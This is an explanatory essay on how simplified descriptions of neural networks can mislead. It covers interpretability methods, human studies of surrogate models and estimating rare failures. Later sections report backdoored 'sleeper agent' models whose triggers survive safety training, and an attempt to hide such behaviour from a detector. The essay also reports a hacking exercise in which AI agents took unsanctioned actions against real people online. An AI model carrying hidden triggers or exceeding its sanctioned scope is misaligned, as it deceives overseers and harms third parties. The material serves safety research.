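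The experimental results conflict less. Both groups found the order of the names in GPT-2's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Wu and colleagues got the predicted answer on about 70% of swaps there, but only 4% in the disputed layer, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much a swap reduces the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. In one case this preference fell by 46.7%, although only 4.2% of answers changed as predicted. The measure can reach about 50% when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, which doesn't change the answer.

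### How permissive the tests are

Distributed alignment search uses an alignment map to connect a network's internal states to a proposed algorithm. In the method's original form, the map can only rotate the states. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then, under assumptions they consider reasonable, every network that performs a task matches every algorithm for that task.

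A central assumption is that different inputs always produce different internal states. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the input from the state and rearrange the states to fit any algorithm. The map, in effect, performs the computation that the account attributes to the network.

Such maps can also be found in practice. On the task with two names, the researchers used them to reach 100% agreement on swaps in language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so a researcher who allows any map can find steps that don't exist. Rotations came close to 100% only once a model was fully trained, which makes a restricted map more informative. But there is growing evidence that networks store some properties in ways that a rotation cannot capture, so a researcher who allows only rotations may miss a real step.

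Even a linear map, which can stretch and mix directions but not bend them, can produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the absurd account that a language model gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones, as in "the woman are". The model, Pythia-1b, follows ordinary English grammar, but the researchers found a linear map with which swapping the subject's gender switched the verb between singular and plural. The map combined a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects with an unrelated direction that controls the verb. They call this a parasite feature, and regard the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as a special case. Each direction can have a real use elsewhere in the model, so neither has to be ignored or inactive.

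A parasite feature is more misleading when the account it supports is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it might do so by recording whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the model keeps such a record, replacing the first sum's record with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a map that made such swaps work using a plane. When they removed this plane from the model, its accuracy fell only to 98.8%.

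Removing random planes left an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points. The plane may therefore contribute slightly to addition, and other parts of the model may have compensated for its loss, but the model can evidently carry digits without it. Swapping a feature tests whether it can control an output, while removing it tests whether the model needs it. An account that passes only the swapping test may describe a mechanism that the map created.

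### Replacement models

Swap tests start with a proposed account. Another approach is to train a simpler component to do part of the network's work and then trace what that component does. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a replacement model for an 18-layer language model. The researchers replaced the original model's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks of simple units that follow each attention step.

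The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features, which are units that training encourages to stay at zero on most inputs. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed output of the perceptrons at that layer and later ones. If y is the output of the original perceptrons and ŷ is the reconstruction, training minimises

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × (penalty for active features),

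added up over the layers. As in the formula for fitting rules and trees, a larger λ gives a simpler description and a worse fit. A prompt that activates only a few features is much easier to trace than one that involves thousands of units.

According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, an online summary of the paper, the largest replacement model and the original model have the same most likely next token on 50% of prompts. TREPAN's trees had much higher fidelity, but they chose among only a few classes, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, several of which may be almost equally likely.

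To study a particular prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model, adding error terms so that it gives exactly the same output as the original. If the original perceptrons output (3.0, 1.0) and the features give (2.8, 0.4), the error term is (0.2, 0.6). The error terms guarantee matching outputs however poor the features are, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the output.

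The error terms contain whatever the features did not reconstruct, which may be harmless noise or a step that determines the answer. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for this method, calculates how strongly each error term affects the features and the output. It shows the errors as nodes in an attribution graph, alongside the active features and the prompt's tokens. A reader can therefore see how much of an effect comes from errors, but not what the errors represent, because they have no readable labels. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as revealing a model's steps only partially.

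The local model also keeps the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. This makes the connections between features linear, so their contributions can be added up, but the graph cannot show why the model attended to one word rather than another. In the bracket models, the second layer mainly selected which bracket to attend to, and a graph of this kind would not explain that selection.

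Each graph covers one prompt, so wider claims require comparing several graphs. In a second paper, Anthropic applied the method to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Willison highlights one finding in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, that the same prompt in three languages activates similar circuits. The graphs are only hypotheses about the original model, but researchers can test them by setting a feature to a new value and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

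### Descriptions in words

A feature becomes readable only when someone describes what activates it, and a language model can write these descriptions. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to describe individual units in GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 text samples marked with a unit's activity and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the unit's activity on other text, and the researchers scored the explanation by comparing the prediction with the real activity.

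A score for how well an explanation predicts a unit's activity depends on the choice of test passages. Suppose a unit responds to the names of fruits and the explanation is "words about food". If the passages mention fruit but no other food, the predictions will be almost perfect. A passage about bread and cheese would expose the mistake, because the explanation predicts activity but the unit is inactive.

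Predicting a unit's activity well also doesn't show that the unit affects what the model writes. Huang and colleagues (2023), cited by Wu and colleagues, tested the GPT-4 explanations and found that units whose activity correlated strongly with a concept could have little or no effect on the model's predictions in tasks that used the concept. A description such as "this unit represents years" may therefore be accurate about when the unit is active but not help predict how the model will complete a date.

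### Training with fewer connections

Researchers can also make the network itself simpler. In 2025, a group at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. For a narrow task, such as choosing the quotation mark to end a piece of text in a program, they removed as many parts as they could while keeping the model's performance on that task. The remaining circuit was often small enough for a person to follow.

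This approach loses much less detail in the description, but the sparse transformer it describes is less capable than an ordinary one of the same size. The researchers found that sparser weights gave simpler circuits but worse performance. Larger sparse models improved this trade-off, but they had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The circuits also describe only the sparse models. The researchers had early results on connecting these to existing models with ordinary weights, but this again requires translating between two networks that may not fully match.

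## Do people understand the simpler description, and can it mislead them?

A surrogate can match a network on almost every input and still be useless to the person reading it. Researchers test whether people understand a description by asking them to use it and scoring their answers. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used three kinds of question. Suppose the description is this rule for the metro compressor: "report a fault if the pressure is low and the oil is hot".

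- In a simulation question, the participant sees the readings and predicts the model's answer.
- In a verification question, the participant also sees an answer and decides whether it follows from the rule.
- In a counterfactual question, one of the readings changes and the participant decides whether this makes a difference to the answer.

Other experiments test whether people notice the model's mistakes. Researchers usually record accuracy and response time, and many also ask participants how confident they are or how difficult they found the task.

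A perfect score on these questions shows only that someone can apply the description. How well they can then predict the network also depends on fidelity. Suppose a network answers yes or no, a surrogate has 90% fidelity, and a reader applies the surrogate correctly 80% of the time. If the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the surrogate's, the share of cases in which the reader predicts the network correctly is

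0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The second term covers the cases where the surrogate's mistake and the reader's mistake cancel out. A cruder surrogate with 85% fidelity, which the reader applies correctly 95% of the time, gives the reader a 0.815 chance of predicting the network correctly. Simplifying a description can therefore improve people's predictions of the network even though it lowers fidelity.

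### Tables, trees and rules

The same logic can be presented in several formats. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, tested which format people use best. A decision table has an entry for each combination of conditions, so a reader can find the matching entry and read off the answer. According to Lage and colleagues, people in this credit-scoring experiment preferred tables and were more accurate with them than with the other formats.

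Tables aren't always the best format. Lage and colleagues also cite a 1992 study by Subramanian and others in which users preferred trees to tables for games. A full table can also double in size with each extra yes-or-no condition. In another comparison, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted a decision tree from a model that predicted patients' risk of diabetes. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. The philosopher Páez reports in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the extracted tree than with a rule list.

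### What slows readers down

Lage and colleagues studied which features make a rule list hard to use. They recruited 900 people online and gave them rules that supposedly described the food preferences or medical treatment of aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. They wrote the rules by hand, which let them vary one kind of complexity at a time. One kind was the number of new concepts a list defined. For example, a list might define "unsettled" as "rainy and grumpy" and then use that word in later rules.

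The table gives the estimated extra time per question, among people who answered correctly.

| Change to the rules | Medicine questions | Recipe questions |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each line's output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 seconds (not significant) | 0.9 seconds (not significant) |

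One new concept slowed readers about as much as five or six extra lines. A program that measures size by counting lines could therefore shorten a description by adding concepts, yet make it slower to use. People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when each concept had its own name and definition than when every rule spelled out the conditions in full, although Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite.

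The same may be true of names like LOW and HIGH. A reader who has to look up each landmark may work faster with the numbers. But each question in the experiment concerned a different alien, so participants had little chance to get used to the concepts. An engineer who reads the same names every day might not need the extra time.

None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the effects appeared in response time instead. They also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people. Their results therefore describe people who can already use such rules and have time to do so. An operator responding to an alarm may not have that time.

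People got counterfactual questions wrong more often than simulation questions, and in the experiment on length they took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer them. Someone who wants to know how to get a different decision on a loan has to answer a counterfactual question.

### A crude explanation of song recommendations

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested whether people learn more from a simplified or a fuller account of a model. They built a music recommender that found listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs with an ensemble of 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to the songs it recommended to them, read explanations on paper and said why they thought the system had picked each song.

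The explanations differed in soundness (how truthfully they described the system) and completeness (how much of it they described). Two of the four groups got a surrogate instead of the real trees. One group's surrogate was a single tree fitted to the ensemble's outputs, and the other's was a tree with only one split. Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's understanding by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

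| Explanation of the song choice | Information about the rest of the system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of the real trees | Most | Three of the four highest scores |
| Single surrogate tree | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| Sample of the real trees | Least | Among the lowest scores |
| Surrogate with one split | Most | Second-highest average score, but the three lowest ratings for trust |

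The researchers had expected the medium explanation to offer the best balance, but most people in that group understood little. This may be partly because the scoring counted it as an error to say that the system followed a single path through one decision tree, which is what a participant who took the single surrogate tree literally would have said. The penalty is reasonable, because the surrogate had given them a false belief about how the system worked.

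People who saw the one-split surrogate could sometimes tell that it was too simple. One of them, who kept seeing explanations that mentioned loudness, said, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that". Such distrust is useful if it makes a reader look for a better explanation, but Kulesza and colleagues warn that it may lead people to ignore explanations altogether.

More detail also had drawbacks. People who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others, and they did badly if they weren't also shown an overview of the whole system. The groups had only four or five members each, so one or two unusually attentive people could have changed the ranking. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a complete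 list of its inputs.

### Failing to notice a bad prediction

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who understand a model notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments.

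The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It works for ordinary apartments, but the researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its predicted price was far too high.

As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting what the model would say. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. This was a missed opportunity, since participants would have been more accurate on average if they had simply copied the model. On the three-bathroom apartment, seeing the formula made people less likely to correct the error in three of the four experiments:

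| Participants | Design | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | Real New York prices | Worse |
| 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | Worse |
| 1,000 | People made their own estimate before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 800 | Half the people got a warning about the unusual layout | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

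Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, and so does the third experiment, in which people had to study each apartment before the model could distract them. People who couldn't see the formula may also have had an accidental advantage, because they seem to have assumed that the model would account for the layout. They therefore expected a lower price and were less ready to accept the one it gave.

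The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and a professional valuer might have noticed the bathrooms immediately. Even so, the results show that being able to predict a model's output is different from being able to judge it. Someone using only a simulation test would have rated the two-feature formula as the most comprehensible version and missed the harm on the three-bathroom apartment.

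### Trust in a model that uses race

In the apartment experiments, people saw only true information about the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, instead studied descriptions that closely match a model's outputs but misrepresent what it bases them on. Their model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which features such a model should use. The students most often wanted it to use previous jail terms and missed court dates, and most often objected to race and gender.

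The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three descriptions of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Includes race and gender | Includes jail terms and missed court dates | Students who would deploy the model |
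|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Description with both pairs of features | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Description with neither pair | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Description with only the wanted pair | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

With 41 students split between four groups, 9.1% is probably one person out of eleven. The percentages are rough, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. Fidelity can't explain it, because all three descriptions matched the model almost equally well. The students' written reasons suggest they decided mainly by whether race and gender appeared.

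A description can leave out race and gender and still have high fidelity if other features carry the same information, as oil temperature and motor current did in the earlier example of two trees. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can be misleading in this way.

The researchers had told the students that the descriptions showed correlations, not causes, but this warning didn't prevent the mistake. Letting people ask questions may work better. Six other students used a program that could show how the model treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one trusted the model. This result is promising, but the group was very small, and the method depends on people knowing which question to ask.

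### Should surrogates be used at all?

Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on surrogates for high-stakes decisions. If a surrogate always agreed with the original model, people could use it instead. If it sometimes disagrees, it is wrong about the model in those cases, and a reader who has only the surrogate can't tell which cases they are. Rudin concludes that people should make these decisions with models simple enough to understand directly.

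In the bail experiment, though, the students were misled mainly because they assumed that the model used the listed features. The description that included race and gender disagreed with the model on only 1.1% of test cases, and the most trusted description on only 1.8%. A surrogate that never disagreed on the test data could have misled them in the same way, so the case against surrogates is stronger than the argument from disagreement suggests. The experiment also supports Rudin's remedy, since nearly everyone who read the model's actual rules refused to deploy it.

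The apartment experiments are less favourable to the remedy. The formula people saw was the model itself, not a surrogate, and reading it made them worse at catching a serious mistake. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and noticing how much it added for each bathroom. A simple model can therefore help an auditor who has time to look for weaknesses before anyone uses it, without helping a person who receives its predictions one at a time to catch its mistakes.

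A simple model must also perform well enough to replace the complex one. Páez describes a study by Jung and colleagues (2017) of 165,000 bail cases, in which rules based only on age and previous failure to appear in court did as well as random forests with 64 features. But the tree extracted from the simulated running robot's network was too large to read and still performed worse than the network.

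Páez defends simple surrogates by comparing them to toy models in science, which are extremely simple and often deliberately false. The ideal gas model, for instance, assumes that molecules are infinitely small and never collide, yet it helps explain why gases follow Boyle's law, which relates pressure to volume. Philosophers disagree about whether a false model can provide real understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig thinks it does so only "in an honorific sense". Páez sides with Catherine Elgin, who thinks a model need only be "true enough", and that what counts as true enough depends on the context.

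He thinks a surrogate is valuable if it helps people use the original model successfully and draw correct inferences about it. For example, it might show someone what to change to get a different decision. He doesn't claim that a surrogate reveals the true causes of the model's output, because surrogates that use different features can fit the same model equally well.

By this standard, the description that the law students trusted most fails for anyone deciding whether the model discriminates. It falsely implies that changing a defendant's race would never change the prediction. The same description might be true enough for a clerk who only needs to anticipate the model's predictions for similar defendants. We can therefore use Páez's account to reject a misleading surrogate, but only after someone has specified what the surrogate is for and checked it against the model for that purpose.

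The music experiment gives the defence some support. People who saw the crudest surrogate together with a full overview of the system had the second-highest average score, so a false account of one part didn't stop them from understanding others. The group with the single surrogate tree and less of an overview did much worse, which suggests that the high score was mostly due to the overview.

Páez acknowledges there is little evidence about which surrogates people understand. He cites a survey of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included user studies. Two of his three main examples fit Rudin's position better than his own. Jung and colleagues fitted their rules to court data, and Letham and colleagues (2015) fitted rule lists for stroke risk to patient data, so both produced simple models that people could use directly. Only the third example, the diabetes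 tree, was a surrogate for an opaque model, and it performed worse than that model.

The comparison with gases is also imperfect in an important way, because physicists know what the ideal gas model ignores and roughly when it stops working, for example at very high pressures. The law students didn't know that their description had left out race, and they couldn't have found out by reading it more carefully.

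## Why do rare dangerous inputs disappear from the description?

The researchers in the bail experiment left race out of the description on purpose, but the engineer who wrote "the nearer the obstacle, the harder it brakes" accidentally left out the five centimetres where the car fails to brake. Such an omission can have three separate causes. Measures like fidelity are averages, so they weight each error by how often it occurs, not by how much harm it does. Programs that build descriptions penalise large descriptions or require many examples in each leaf, which removes small regions. The sample of inputs may also contain no examples of the failure.

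Fixing one of these causes does not fix the others. An engineer who samples 100,000 distances will have about 50 from the gap, but a program that requires at least 100 examples per leaf will still merge them with their neighbours. Without that requirement, the program could give the gap its own leaf, but only if the sample included distances from the gap, and a sample of 1,000 might include none. Including the gap also barely raises a description's fidelity, so an engineer who compares scores might reasonably choose a shorter description that omits it.

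### Frequency and harm

If every distance is equally likely, the network fails with probability 0.0005. For someone who knows only the simple description, the average uncertainty about whether the car brakes, measured as conditional entropy, is

−0.0005 log₂ 0.0005 − 0.9995 log₂ 0.9995 ≈ 0.006 bits.

A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. A failure with probability 0.0005 would carry about 11 bits of surprise, about the same as eleven heads in a row. The average surprise is still tiny because those 11 bits are multiplied by 0.0005.

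A fleet of 10,000 cars that each meet 100 obstacles would use the network a million times and fail to brake about 500 times. Neither fidelity nor entropy measures the consequences of these failures. Both would be the same if the network controlled the windscreen wipers and each failure meant one missed wipe.

### What a clean test run rules out

If engineers test the network at n random distances, the chance that every test misses the gap is (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the highest failure rate still plausible after n tests without a failure.

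| Random tests | Chance that all miss the gap | 95% upper bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.003 |
| 6,000 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If each test fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A failure rate above 3/n would therefore produce no failures less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper aimed at surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

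After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is still 3,000 failures in a million uses. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is below the network's true failure rate, so the engineers would be falsely reassured in the 0.7% of cases where all 10,000 tests miss the gap. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion would take three billion clean tests.

The bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it as a cautious estimate can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose an old braking system fails 0.2% of the time and a new one has passed all 1,000 of its tests. An engineer who treats the new system's bound of 0.3% as its failure rate would keep the old one. But if every failure rate was equally likely before the tests, there is an 87% chance that the new system is better.

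The rule requires independent tests with a constant probability of failure, according to a textbook summary from O'Reilly. Neither condition is likely to hold on the road. A car that follows a lorry at a steady 40.02 metres stays in the gap, so one failure leads to another. If traffic keeps most obstacles between 35 and 45 metres away, with every distance in that range equally likely, the probability of failure rises to 0.005. This is ten times the rate in testing and higher than the bound from 1,000 clean tests. Random tests also cannot put a limit on failures when someone else chooses the inputs, because a person who knows about the gap could place an obstacle 40.02 metres ahead and make the car fail every time.

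### Weighting errors by cost

An obvious remedy is to count dangerous errors more heavily. If c(x) is the cost of a wrong description at input x, the quantity to minimise when fitting a surrogate becomes

(1/N) Σᵢ c(xᵢ) [g(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)] + λ × size(g).

If all errors are weighted equally, the two splits that would isolate the gap add 0.002 to the size penalty and remove only 0.0004 of disagreement. The splits become worthwhile if each missed failure to brake counts as more than five ordinary errors. If it counts as 1,000, they reduce the sum of the size penalty and weighted disagreement by about 0.4. A program with a minimum leaf size would also have to measure leaves by total weight instead of number of examples, or it would still discard the gap.

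However, the sum includes only the sampled inputs. If none of them lies in the gap, the weight of 1,000 doesn't change which tree is best. Even with known examples, weighting may not be enough. For example, the metro surrogate still missed one fault after repeated reweighting.

Someone also has to decide in advance which errors are dangerous. This is easy for brakes, because an engineer can give a large weight to any failure to brake without knowing the distance at which it happens. It is much harder for a language model, which can cause harm in ways nobody has listed, and an unforeseen kind of harm gets the same weight as a harmless error.

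### Behaviour tied to a trigger

Some failures depend on a specific cue. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared and then to behave harmfully. The trigger can be as ordinary as the current year in a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer writes for a model), an example from *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026).

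According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the harmful behaviour could survive standard safety training, including training on good answers, training on human ratings and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in testing but kept the behaviour. The researchers had deliberately put the behaviour into the models, so the experiment does not show how often it arises by accident.

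A model might behave dangerously only when a prompt contains a trigger such as next year's date. That date never appears in this year's tests, but it may appear in every prompt after New Year. The description "The model is helpful" could then be completely accurate in December and completely wrong in January, and running more tests with this year's date would not reveal the problem.

Most methods for detecting such behaviour require some information about it, such as the form of the trigger or some labelled examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to do without this. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the result is in effect a surrogate that hasn't learned the hidden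 behaviour. They then compare the two models on 518 groups of ten other prompts and look for unusually large differences.

One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't trigger the quote, but on those prompts the difference between this model and the clean model was still 6.1 standard deviations above normal. On prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise in general, it was 2.7. An investigator could therefore find a clue without guessing the exact trigger. The researchers also tried to hide the behaviour by training the suspect model to keep its internal states close to the clean model's. This made the trigger work less than half the time, although they tested it only on this behaviour.

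The method helps much less when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. It also gave only a weak signal for political censorship in two Chinese models. All the models were small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers also deliberately wrote a few of the prompt groups to be close to triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no hidden behaviour.

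### Estimating failures that random tests miss

If the dangerous behaviour is known but rare, researchers can estimate its probability without waiting for it to appear in ordinary tests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this work as "still in its infancy". *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls the problem low-probability estimation and points out that a run of tests with no failures can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

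One solution is importance sampling, which draws more tests from the regions where failure is likely and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose an engineer tests the braking network at 1,000 random distances between 39.5 and 40.5 metres. About 50 of them will fall in the gap. This one-metre range has only a hundredth of the original probability, so each failure counts as a hundredth, and the estimated failure probability is 50/1,000/100 = 0.0005. But the engineer has to know where failures are likely, and the estimate leaves out any failure outside that metre. In general, if p(x) is the original probability of an input and q(x) is its probability in the new sample, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x), and q must not be zero wherever a failure could occur.

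Wu and Hilton tested the idea on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random sequences of several kinds, such as English words or pieces of Python code, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They used 4.3 billion runs per setting to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They gave each method the equivalent of 65,536 runs.

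The importance sampling methods used the gradients of the model's output to find tokens that made the target more likely. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) estimates the target's probability without searching for inputs that produce it. It records the model's final internal states, splits each into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The calculation assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may be false.

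Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by QLD. Fitting a bell curve to the model's scores was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods that don't search for inputs, because searching can be hopeless. Their example is a network that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function used in cryptography. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

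The costs of different errors matter here too. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

Lower scores are better, and an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. This scoring suits someone who fears missing a danger more than raising a false alarm. But an estimate of zero gets an infinite score, so the researchers had to adjust the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know.

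Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, introduced a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. On the same models, they found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate. At each stage, their own method keeps the internal states closest to producing the target, makes altered copies of them and raises the threshold. If a tenth of the states pass each of six thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

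With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the staged method did best on two of the three models and tied with QLD on the third. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, QLD did better because most of its errors were overestimates. An engineer therefore has to know how serious each kind of error is before choosing an estimator.

These experiments are still far from the failures people worry about. The inputs were sequences of independently chosen tokens, and each output was a single token, which a developer could block. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that beats random sampling without running any samples, but only for wide, untrained networks.

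### One question, many answers

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always took the most likely next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

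The second figure depends heavily on the program that judged the answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of safe requests would have at least one flagged answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

To save samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by changing its internal states in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sampled from this version and used importance sampling to correct the result. The estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model and shift their effort towards partial answers that seem more likely to become harmful.

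Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes about once in eight million attempts. When they reworded the request in 25 ways with much the same meaning, the estimate for the worst version was 28%. The description "the model refuses this request" would be very accurate for the original wording but dangerously misleading for that version.

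### Forecasting from the worst test queries

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst query will be after release, when a model receives far more queries than anyone has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from the most dangerous test queries. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then take the ten highest values and fit a straight line between

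−log(−log p) and log n,

where a query with probability p is among the top 1 in n. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries rarer than any in the test. A made-up example shows how quickly the risk can grow:

| Query's rank | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (tested) | 16 | 0.0000001 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (tested) | 8 | 0.0003 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 0.02 |
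| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 0.14 |

The value of −ln p halves at each step, so the points lie on the required line. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably show nothing wrong, but 100,000 queries after release would probably include one that produces the behaviour about one time in seven.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of settings, including tests with only 100 queries, it was that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of the worst ten. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one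 specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

The total risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The forecasts assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model, and they forecast for at most a thousand times as many queries as they tested. The method also needs some sign of danger in the test queries. Tests of the braking network at 39 and 41 metres do not reveal the gap between them, and a model with a well-hidden trigger may look equally safe on every ordinary query.

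### "Stays within its task"

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise on simulated computer networks 122 times, using seven models as AI agents, which work through many steps without supervision. "The agent stays within its task" accurately summarises 112 of the runs, or 92%. In the other ten, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

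| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

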